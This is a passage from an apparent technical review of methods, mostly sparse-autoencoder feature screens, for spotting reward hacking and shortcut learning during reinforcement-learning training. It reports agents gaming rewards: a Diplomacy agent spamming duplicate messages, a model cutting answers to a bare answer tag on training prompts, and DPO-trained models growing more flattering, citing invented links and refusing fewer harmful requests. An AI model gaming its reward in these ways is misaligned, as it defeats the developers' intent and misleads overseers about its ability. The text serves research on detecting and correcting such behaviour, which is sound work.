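Early agreement between a proxy and the true reward can break down even when nobody has designed a loophole. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran many experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They paired true rewards with proxies of varying similarity and increased the strength of optimisation step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. This percentage depends on which environments and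 proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

### A gold score on some rollouts

In the ideal example, the analyst needs to run the hidden tests on only one passing rollout that contains feature A to learn whether A marks honest solutions or hacks. With noisy features, the analyst needs to test more rollouts, but can still skip the failing ones, since the uncertainty is over which passing rollouts are honest solutions and which are hacks.

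This assumes that the shortcut gets a low gold score. A program that special-cases the visible tests will fail the hidden ones, but an agent that has found a way to read or edit the hidden tests may pass them. In a chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too. A score that works as a gold score may stop working once it becomes the training reward.

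A gold score also doesn't separate hitchhiker features from goal-tracking ones. Suppose tidy comments appear in 80% of the early honest solutions, 20% of the hacks and 20% of the failures. The feature for comments has a correlation of 0.45 with the proxy reward and 0.57 with the gold score. Hidden tests would show that this feature is not a shortcut, but not that it is irrelevant to solving the problem.

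### Environments that separate the goals: CoinRun

A well-known example of two goals earning the same reward comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

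This wasn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct and running past the coin earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction. In reward hacking, the unintended behaviour still scores well, so a low score won't reveal it. But the training data leave the same ambiguity in both cases, and CoinRun shows that many goals can fit one reward.

The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so they had learned different substitutes for the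 coin.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "yellow" or "line", and the training reward was the same for either goal.

Few new levels were needed to break the tie. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level coped with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) used levels with moved coins but gave the agent no reward information in them. The agent kept learning in those levels and went back for coins in situations where a standard agent stayed stuck. The same study found that simple success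 rates can be misleading, since the standard agent picked up 59% of the moved coins but a baseline agent picked up 56%.

All of these remedies required somebody to suspect that the coin's position mattered. A program generated a different layout for each CoinRun level, but the coin was still always at the right-hand end. The equivalent remedy in coding would be to hide the tests on some problems, so that special-casing earns no reward there. This would work only against shortcuts that use the visible tests.

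### Paired prompts: "Spurious Tool Use"

Some shortcuts depend on a cue in the prompt. An analyst who suspects a cue can give the model each question twice, with and without the cue, and compare the results. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that could search the web or run Python code.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python is useful. The main reward depended only on the final answer. In each run they added one irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a made-up web-index label, a "reference" tag or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. During training, the rules "search when the question needs facts" and "search when the cue is present" therefore led to the same action.

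The test used mathematics problems, where search doesn't help. For the agent trained with the web-index label, the label raised its search rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 39.2 points, from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems from DeepMath, the rise was 19.9 points. For agents trained without a cue, adding one of the cues at test time raised the rate by less than 2 points.

The web-index label hardly affected accuracy. The agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with it and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers barely reveals that anything is wrong. The instruction about answer tags did more harm, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. Yang and colleagues stress that an agent can make an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Their results support this more clearly for the web-index label than for the answer tags.

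Reliance on such a cue would be hard to detect from reward correlations. The cue is part of the prompt, so a feature that only detects it has a within-prompt correlation of zero. A feature for the model's decision to search could correlate with reward, but on the training questions that decision looks the same whether the cue or the question prompted it.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the link by varying how many of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction went with search:

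| Cue goes with search | Rise in search rate, DeepMath | Rise in search rate, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The large drop between 80% and 70% comes from only one cue, one model and a single run of 30 training steps at each level. The threshold was different in other experiments. In CoinRun, two levels in a hundred made a large difference. The small model in Soubki and colleagues' hint experiment learned to follow the user even when half of the hints in training were wrong. Counterexamples in the training data let an analyst tell the two explanations apart, but the model may still learn the shortcut.

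A perfect link between cue and tool did not always produce a shortcut either. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems instead, the agent made few extra Python calls on factual questions compared with the controls. They suggest that the agent learns a shortcut only to a tool it is learning to use well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as code-like cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. Cue and tool co-occurred equally in all these runs, so an analyst could not have used their co-occurrence to predict which runs would produce a shortcut.

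An analyst who uses paired prompts assumes that they have guessed the cue and that adding it changes nothing else about the task. The second assumption is doubtful for the answer-tag instruction, because even before training, the model solved 54.6% of the DeepMath problems with the instruction and 58.2% without it.

### A second grader or a human reader

A second grader can separate the honest feature from the hack feature even if it is less reliable than a gold score. Suppose it approves 80% of the honest solutions and 30% of the hacks. Among passing rollouts, the honest feature will then correlate positively with its approval, and the hack feature negatively. The grader can make many mistakes as long as it approves honest solutions more often than hacks. But if it makes the same mistake as the first grader, for example because it also uses only the visible tests, it won't help separate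 the two features.

Yang and colleagues used a second grader of this kind during training. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. The cues then increased searches by at most 0.3 points, with no overall loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems. However, they report this result only for mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. Someone also had to know to look for unnecessary tool calls in order to instruct the judge.

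A human who reads the texts on which a feature is strong may not need such instructions. Someone who sees that feature B is strong on copied test answers, and knows that the designers wanted general code, can identify it as shortcut-tracking. This works if the texts make the feature's role clear and the reader recognises the exploit, and CoinRun suggests that neither is guaranteed. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but someone who saw only the maps could still have concluded that the coin mattered. The researchers avoided this conclusion because they had already compared screens with and without a coin.

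## Screening features across training runs

A person can read example texts for a few dozen features, but a large SAE has hundreds of thousands. Screening uses statistics to cut them down to a list short enough to read.

### The procedure

A full screen has six steps:

1. Save the model at several checkpoints during training and sample rollouts from each, with several rollouts per prompt. Record every rollout's reward.
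2. Run the rollouts through a model with an SAE attached, and record each feature's strength on the tokens that the trained model wrote. Leave out the prompt and any tool responses.
3. Pool each feature's token values into one number per rollout.
4. Correlate this number with a target, such as the advantage, the reward or the training step.
5. Repeat the test on rollouts that played no part in the first ranking, and keep the features that pass again.
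6. Read the texts on which the remaining features are strongest, and decide what each feature represents.

The first five steps need at most the proxy reward, so they are grade 1. Reading the texts makes the whole screen grade 2. The studies below interpret their features, unlike the GSM8K experiment by Soubki and colleagues, but most do not repeat the ranking on fresh rollouts.

### Chance hits

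A 1% test passes one in a hundred features that have no relation to the target. If none of 262,000 features had any relation to it, an analyst should still expect the following numbers of hits:

| Rule for keeping a feature | Expected false hits |
|---|---|
| 1% test, one way of pooling and correlating | 2,620 |
| 1% test, best of eight ways | 2,620 to 21,000 |
| 1% test, passed again in the same direction on fresh rollouts | 13 |
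| A cut-off with a 1% risk of even one false hit | 0.01 |

The strictest rule can also remove the features that matter. With 900 rollouts, a correlation must exceed about 0.09 to pass the 1% test and about 0.18 to pass the strict cut-off. If 40% of rollouts pass the visible tests and 2% of all rollouts are hacks, a feature present in every hack and nowhere else has a correlation of 0.17, just below the strict cut-off. Testing twice, on 450 rollouts each time, requires a correlation of only about 0.12 in each half, which this feature would usually reach.

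These figures assume that rollouts are independent, but rollouts to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. One remedy is to shuffle the rewards among the rollouts to each prompt at each checkpoint, rerun the whole search, and repeat this many times with a new shuffle each time. The average number of features that pass on shuffled data estimates the number of false hits, and it accounts for trying eight methods and keeping the best.

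### Length, difficulty and pooling

More data removes features that correlate with reward by chance, but not those whose correlation has a misleading cause. The most common such cause is probably rollout length. For example, if passing rollouts have 1,200 tokens and failing ones have 450, a feature that is active at random on one token in a thousand, whatever the text is about, will on average be active more times in passing rollouts.

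| Pooling method | Passing rollouts | Failing rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (average number of active tokens) | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Presence (share of rollouts with the feature) | 70% | 36% |
| Mean (share of tokens with the feature) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If half of the rollouts pass, the presence of this meaningless feature has a correlation of 0.34 with reward, far above any of the cut-offs. The maximum has a similar bias because a longer text has more chances to reach a high value. The mean avoids this bias but dilutes the signal from short hacks.

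Comparing only rollouts of similar length would remove this false hit, but it would also hide a hack that works by making answers shorter or longer.

Using advantages removes most false hits caused by prompt difficulty, but not those caused by length, because passing rollouts may be longer than failing ones even for the same prompt.

### Searching by training step: a Diplomacy agent

Yan and colleagues screened a model that was learning Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make and break alliances, and compete for territory. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, with GRPO for 25 steps of 128 games each. The reward had several parts:

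- 1 point for each supply centre gained (the territories that decide the game), and minus 1 for each one lost
- 0.2 points for each centre above the starting number
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and a penalty of 0.05 in other phases
- minus 0.1 for a malformed tool call

The screen covered 900 games from a successful run, 36 from each step. Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through Gemma 3 27B and used a public SAE for its layer 31 to get the 262,000 features. They counted only text that the agent wrote. They gave each feature eight scores by combining the four ways of pooling with two measures of association: Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction.

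They usually correlated features with the training step rather than the reward. This correlation can't distinguish between games from the same step, so it compares later versions of the model with earlier ones, not successful games with unsuccessful ones. A positive correlation means that the feature became more common during training, for whatever reason. If the agent had used a hack equally often from the first step to the last, the hack's feature would have had no correlation with the step, even if the hack earned reward every time.

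Correlating features with the training step has the advantage of measuring what actually changed, whereas a reward correlation forecasts what training will amplify. Gemma stayed the same throughout, so a given transcript always produced the same feature strengths. The transmission term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and all of the change is due to selection.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be with 900 independent games, because the games come from only 25 versions of the model. A chance change in one version may show up in all 36 of its games. For correlations between step averages and the step number, the 1% significance cut-off is about 0.51. Splitting the games at random would not help much, since both halves would contain games from the same 25 versions, so a proper retest needs a second training run.

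About 60% of the features correlated positively with training step. This may be because the agent wrote more as training went on, which would raise most features' values under sum, presence or maximum pooling.

Yan and colleagues repeated the search with each game's raw reward as the target, and about the same share of the resulting hypotheses passed their validation tests. The model played its games in groups that shared a random seed for the opponents, so some of the correlations with raw reward may reflect which opponents were easier to beat.

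### Duplicate messages and duplicate diaries

One feature from the successful run activated strongly when the agent sent the same message repeatedly. Fifty messages earn 1 point, the same as a supply centre, so the agent can easily collect reward by repeating itself without playing better. While reading these transcripts, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earn nothing. The features for the two behaviours were highly correlated, and keyword searches confirmed that both features matched the text.

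The message feature is shortcut-tracking and the diary feature looks like a hitchhiker. Both features rose together, so the correlations could not have separated them. Yan and colleagues could tell them apart because they had written the reward function and knew it rewarded messages but not diary entries. This makes the finding a clear success for a grade 2 screen, but someone without access to the reward function would have seen only an agent that repeats itself.

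Other features are harder to classify. The agent increasingly took on a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, and the related features rose sharply at step 13. The persona could be a hitchhiker, or it could contribute to winning by helping the agent negotiate.

### Can people use the results?

Yan and colleagues used a language model to group features with similar descriptions. In one test of their interpretations, three developers of the training environment rated how helpful the descriptions were for understanding the run. On a scale from 0 to 1, single features averaged 0.63 and groups averaged 0.85.

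In the next test, three judge models had to identify which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of what had changed. Descriptions of 9 out of 20 single features and 26 out of 29 groups significantly improved the judges' accuracy. However, when a behaviour was described as increasing, the late excerpt came from a passage where the feature was active, while the early excerpt was random. A judge could therefore choose correctly by matching the description to the excerpt, even if the behaviour had not become more common. Yan and colleagues partly address this with a comparison in which both excerpts were random, where the average improvement for SAE features was 7 points instead of 8.

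Thirty-two volunteers did the same task. Without a description they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Of the 12 SAE-based descriptions, 7 improved their accuracy and 5 reduced it. The best one, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 points. A description of the agent's use of foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language. The figures for individual descriptions are rough, since each had only about 15 responses. Still, descriptions that experts call helpful can mislead a reader who has only short excerpts, and the last step of a screen is often to read short excerpts.

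In the final test, Yan and colleagues added ten of the discovered behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score was 43.65, which was 14.2% higher than the 38.20 it averaged with the standard instructions, with a reported p-value of 0.006. This p-value may be too small. The paper describes ten games per condition, which with the reported spreads gives a t-statistic of about 2.06 and a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The published t-statistic of 2.91 fits twenty games per condition. Because the instructions combined all ten behaviours, the result cannot show which ones helped.

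### Comparing a good run with a bad one

A second Diplomacy run stopped improving. Its reward looked similar to the successful run's until step 9, but a classifier using 20 SAE features could distinguish games from the two runs as early as step 6, with an AUROC of at least 0.8. Most of the signal came from one feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use this tool.

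This diagnosis is useful, and the feature tracks a skill that the task requires. The result is weaker evidence of an early warning, because any two training runs will probably diverge in some way, so a classifier might also separate two successful runs. Yan and colleagues also knew which run had failed when they interpreted the difference.

### Searching by reward: solutions that finish

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* describes a search that used reward directly. The researchers took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward rollouts from a public collection. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these rollouts, then looked for features that separated the two groups.

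The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when examples lie closer to their own class than to the other. With all features, the score was 0.005, so the classes were completely mixed. They then kept only the features that separated the classes on their own and projected them onto a map that places similar rollouts near each other, which raised the score to 0.79. They acknowledge that most of this rise comes from the selection, because they chose the features and measured the separation on the same 2,000 rollouts.

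Three controls showed what the features had picked up:

- A classifier that used only words and short phrases separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. The separation therefore did not require access to the model's activations.
- A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning section had ended and whether the text contained a boxed answer reached 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of high-reward rollouts and 69% of low-reward ones.
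- A public SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text, had no feature that passed the selection cut-off. Its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02.

The researchers conclude that the separation largely reflects whether a solution is complete. This is plausible, but the controls only partly support it. The 0.70 has a spread of 0.20. The word classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed words related to answers and structure, so something else in the vocabulary also separates the classes.

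The topic of the problem may be a confounder. The filters did not pair high-reward and low-reward rollouts by problem, and one of the two features the researchers interpret is active on words such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta". This feature might track mathematical reasoning, or just a type of problem on which the model does well. Comparing rollouts for the same problem would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also suggest training the same kind of SAE on rollouts not filtered by reward, which would show whether the filtering made any difference.

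A completeness feature is especially unhelpful for finding hacks, because a program that special-cases the tests is just as finished as an honest one. In a run where many failures are unfinished answers, this feature could rank above both the honest feature and the hack feature.

### Formatting up, problem content down

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features through 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run on mathematics problems. Unlike in the Diplomacy study, the activations came from the model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features differently, so Du and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints. Feature 4974, for example, therefore refers to the same direction throughout the run.

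A feature's drift is its average strength at the last checkpoint minus its average strength at the first. The features that rose most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of new steps. Those that fell most were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text. The main features moved in the same directions in other runs with different data or a different training algorithm. The size of the drift is less certain, because the largest drift at this layer is 0.06 in one analysis, but a single feature has a drift of 0.47 in another.

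Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A feature's strength there is the same for every rollout to that prompt, so selection cannot change its average. All of the drift is therefore transmission, meaning the model came to represent the same prompts differently. The Diplomacy screen measures only change due to selection, so whether the two studies agree is weak evidence about either.

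The emphasis on formatting makes sense because the reward required a correct number inside an answer tag or a box. Du and colleagues also graded the answers without the format requirement, which gives a gold score for mathematical ability.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format (proxy reward) | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format (gold score) | 27.5% | 30.8% |
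| In the required format, correct or not | 9.2% | 53.3% |

The proxy reward more than tripled, but the change in the gold score was well within its margin of error. Few people would call this reward hacking, since the designers asked for the format. Still, the result shows that the features that change most during a successful run may have little to do with ability. In a separate continuation with 2,000 more training steps, the gold score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the model's mathematics.

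Du and colleagues' second method for choosing features correlated each feature's average strength at the 13 checkpoints with the reward at those checkpoints. They kept features with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8, and again found mostly formatting features. This differs from correlating features with reward across rollouts. If the reward rises at every checkpoint, any feature that also rises at every checkpoint has a rank correlation of exactly 1, whatever made it rise. The second method does not independently confirm the first, because both favour features that changed steadily.

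The drift ranking needs no reward, and interpreting the features makes the screen grade 2. The comparison with format-free accuracy uses grade 4 information, but only as a check.

### From 205 tokens to 9

In one heavily trained run from the same study, the model learned to write only an answer tag, which cut its responses to the training prompts from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from two other test sets. Du and colleagues describe this as reward hacking confined to the training distribution. A bare answer must still be correct to earn the reward, so the model may have memorised answers to the training problems.

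Response length was enough to reveal this change. A set of features that Du and colleagues had linked to arithmetic remained stable, so someone monitoring only those features would probably have missed it.

A screen with sum pooling would have had the opposite problem. A feature that is active on a constant share of tokens loses 96% of its summed strength when responses shrink from 205 tokens to 9, so almost every feature would correlate negatively with the training step. Correcting for length would remove these false hits, but it would also hide the drop in length, which was the clearest sign that something had gone wrong.

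### Comparing rollouts to the same question

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse pattern when comparing correct and incorrect rollouts for the same question. It represented each token by its SAE features and scored it by its average similarity to tokens in the other correct rollouts, minus its average similarity to tokens in the other incorrect ones. A feature's score is the average of these token scores over the tokens where the feature is active.

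For geometry problems, the highest-scoring features were about spheres, coordinates and volumes, and the lowest-scoring were about punctuation, pronouns and words such as "if". Features for problem content were therefore associated with success in this study, although Du and colleagues found that training weakened content features.

Differences in the set-ups may explain this. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples with boxed answers in each prompt, so the format probably varied little between rollouts. In the other study, the untrained model used the required format in only 9% of its responses, which made formatting the easiest way to earn more reward. The features that distinguish rewarded rollouts depend on what the model still gets wrong, which changes during training.

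Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their token scores follow correctness. They had a larger model change one step in a rollout, either introducing an error (such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25) or fixing one. The score of the edited tokens fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations across 304 introduced errors and rose by an average of 0.16 across 120 fixes. Everything outside the edit stayed the same, so prompt difficulty and completeness cannot explain these changes.

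This is better evidence of goal-tracking than the other screens provide. But the score measures agreement with successful rollouts, and in this experiment success meant a correct answer. If most passing rollouts in a coding run special-cased the tests, tokens typical of special-casing would score highly. The scores are grade 1 because they need only the correctness verdicts that training already uses, while interpreting the features is grade 2.

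### Whether a frozen SAE stays valid

Reinforcement learning changes the model's activations, so an SAE trained beforehand may gradually stop describing them well. Training one SAE on all checkpoints avoids part of this problem, but it can't be done until the run has finished, and the fit can still be poor. The SAE that Du and colleagues trained this way left about 52% of the variance in activations unexplained at the start of the run and 54% at the end.

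*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also pools activations, here from a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and from a control model. It trains a classifier to detect hacking, so the method is grade 4. *IR³* (2026) applies an SAE to a reconstruction of the reward function and links the features to known kinds of hacking, which requires at least grade 3 information.

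Monitoring a run in progress requires an SAE that already exists. Zhao and colleagues tested such an SAE, trained on ordinary web text, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They ran the same texts through the model before and after reinforcement learning and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. A similarity of 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

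| Texts | Model | Cosine similarity | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 0.957 | |
| Mathematics | After training with GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After training with GSPO, a related algorithm | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Before training | 0.952 | |
| Code | After training with GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After training with GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

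The last column gives the share of the 1,000 most frequently active features that were still among the top 1,000 after training. These results are reassuring for common features, but the loss in reconstruction is larger than it looks. For mathematics with GRPO, if every token had the average similarity, the share of the activation's squared length that the SAE misses would grow from 8.4% to 13.1%.

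Results for one small model may not carry over to others. On mathematics rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a similar SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.799. A feature can also remain common while what it represents changes slightly.

The biggest gap concerns rare features. The top 1,000 make up only 1.5% of this SAE's 65,536 features and would probably not include a feature for a shortcut that appears in 2% of rollouts. The figures in the table would hardly change if that feature's meaning changed during training, or if the SAE had never had a feature for the shortcut.

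## Screening preference data and reward models

The screens above need rollouts from a model during training. When the proxy reward comes from choices between answers, an analyst can start before training begins, because the dataset of choices already exists.

Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. People, or language models standing in for them, make the choices. Developers can train a reward model to score chosen answers higher, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. They can also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods can reinforce anything that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

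A feature's average difference between chosen and rejected answers serves as a reward correlation. If we treat each pair as a GRPO group of two, with a reward of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the covariance between feature and advantage is half the average difference. For example, if bold text appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, the covariance is 0.10 and the correlation is 0.20. Topic and difficulty cancel out because both answers respond to the same prompt. However, the answers may come from models other than the one the developers will train.

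### Early attempts

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to study how accurately a model had learned the preferences behind its feedback. In one task they knew the reward exactly, because it was based on people's sentiment ratings of individual words. They took the five layers that training had changed most, passed their activations through SAEs, and trained a probe to estimate the feedback from the result.

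The probe learned from sets of three sentences that called a film great, okay or awful, so the method requires choosing a concept in advance (grade 3). Marks and colleagues argue that only the contrasted property can fit the labels in a large and varied dataset, but this is true only if nothing else changes along with that property.

In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters and looked for the features whose removal changed its scores most. Several were superficial. The model preferred answers with an added "Thank you. No problem!" and answers that told users they were right, and it penalised web addresses. Removing the matching features usually explained only part of the difference in score. The researchers found it easy to check a suspicion this way, but one of them thought their implementation was unlikely to find spurious features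 in a large dataset without a starting hypothesis. They had not compared the method with reading high-scoring answers and guessing what those answers had in common.

### Splitting a reward into concept scores

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built a method for screening whole datasets and trained models to test its predictions. Goodfire, the company behind the work, sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such methods work.

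They take the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and treat the reward in it as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness or bold text:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) × Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ is the original model and π* the optimal one, cᵢ is the output of a classifier that detects concept i, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. K(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. An analyst who knows the score for an unwanted concept can subtract it and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

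This correction works cleanly only if the concepts are statistically independent, which Bhalla and colleagues state as an assumption. A feature initially rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. If the reward is a sum of scores, this covariance is the sum of the feature's covariances with each score. Suppose the scores for bold text and tables each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the reward is their sum. Both scores then rise at a rate of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the analyst subtracts the bold-text score from the reward, bold text still rises at a rate of 0.5, a third of its original rate, because answers with tables tend to use bold text. Tables now rise at a rate of 1, so the correction has also reduced their rate by a third.

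### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

Bhalla and colleagues applied their screen to Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the preferences come from automated heuristics and judge models rather than direct human choices. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and an SAE with about 65,000 features. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tend to be active together into 814 groups.

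Their main search has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs into 512 regions according to which feature groups are active in either answer. This step ignores which answer was the chosen one, since otherwise the regions would already contain the effect that the test is looking for.
2. For each pair, give a feature +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over each feature group.
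3. Compare the average inside a region with the average outside it, using Welch's two-sample test.

The test statistic is

z = (mean inside − mean outside) ÷ √(s²ᵢₙ/nᵢₙ + s²ₒᵤₜ/nₒᵤₜ)

where s² is the variance and n the number of pairs. Suppose a region has 400 pairs, the averages are 0.30 inside and 0.05 outside, and both standard deviations are 0.5. Then z is about 10, far more than chance would produce in a single test.

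The comparison with other regions corrects for dataset-wide patterns, such as chosen answers being longer. But a concept equally favoured in every region gets a difference of zero, so this ranking would miss a shortcut that works everywhere.

With 512 regions and 814 groups, there are about 417,000 possible comparisons. Bhalla and colleagues keep a result only if its effect has the same direction in two halves of the data. On its own, this check is weak protection against false hits, since about half the chance effects would pass. They also rank results by the smaller of the two effects, which favours differences that are large in both halves.

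A second search selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a group of features, then tests whether the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. An analyst can use this to check whether refusals are favoured for dangerous requests or for ordinary requests for advice, two cases that a single average for refusals would mix.

### What the screen found in Dolci

The first search picked out formatting, standard refusal phrases and the tone of a typical assistant. It also found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. These pairs suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards, and benchmarks confirmed that the model was less resistant after DPO to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

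The second search found narrower patterns:

- flattery in response to speculative physics questions
- fan fiction on questionable subjects
- knowledge of which benchmark a question came from
- web links in answers on sensitive topics

All four became more common after DPO, and the links were almost always invented.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the predictions across many feature groups by comparing the model's answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes for the first search (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the second. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the second figure is lower because many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

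This is better evidence of forecasting than the 0.98 correlation in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, because the predictions did not use the model after training. However, the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the forecast may be less accurate for other kinds of prompts.

### Deciding which concepts are unwanted

GPT-5-mini writes a description of each group, and a person explores the results in an interactive viewer with example prompts and answers. The person then decides which concepts to suppress, keep or strengthen, so the search is grade 2. In one of Bhalla and colleagues' examples, the group responds to discussions of Judaism and Christianity. The viewer shows where in the dataset chosen answers contain more of this material, but the user has to decide whether that is a problem.

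After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones, including those that only look dangerous. Someone who knew only that refusals had become rarer could reasonably see this as an improvement. Identifying both the harm and the benefit required separate benchmarks for harmful and harmless requests.

### How well the four corrections worked

Once a user has chosen an unwanted concept, there are four ways to discourage the model from learning it.

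| Correction | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes tokens or whole pairs in which the concept explains the preference |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward |
| Activation steering | Adds the concept's direction to the model's activations |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that asks for the concept |

Steering and inoculation prompting make the unwanted concept more likely during training. The idea is that if the steering or the instruction already produces the concept, the model's parameters don't need to change to produce it. After training, the developers remove the steering or the instruction.

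For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues express both methods with the same loss. It makes the size of the update from each pair proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ + λA))

Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer. A measures how much more the steering or instruction favours the chosen answer than the rejected one, and λ is the strength of the correction. At the start of training Δ is zero, so an uncorrected pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 if λA is 2 and rises to 0.88 if λA is −2. The model therefore learns less from pairs where the chosen answer has more of the unwanted concept, and more from pairs where the rejected answer does.

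In the first test, the researchers planted five traits, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, each in about 5% of the SFT and DPO examples. In the goblin experiment, 50% of the model's answers on one set of tasks mentioned goblins. The corrections substantially reduced the traits, although filtering out tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer, such as formality. The test evaluated only the corrections, not the search, because the researchers already knew the traits and used example answers to find their directions.

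The second test targeted bold text, em-dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables, one at a time, all of which a simple text search can count. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But correcting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, so the independence assumption failed. Corrections based on SAE features had fewer side effects than those based on linear probes, but removed less formatting overall. This may be because the SAE had split each kind of formatting into several features, and the correction covered only some of them.

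For safeguards, the aim was to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which used a different preference dataset. The results varied by method:

- **Reward shaping** was the only correction that achieved the aim fairly consistently. Increasing its weight could also make safeguards stronger than the data alone would have made them, whereas filtering can only remove a bad influence.
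- **Activation steering** weakened the model's response to the refusal direction when the researchers steered on the chosen answers. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.
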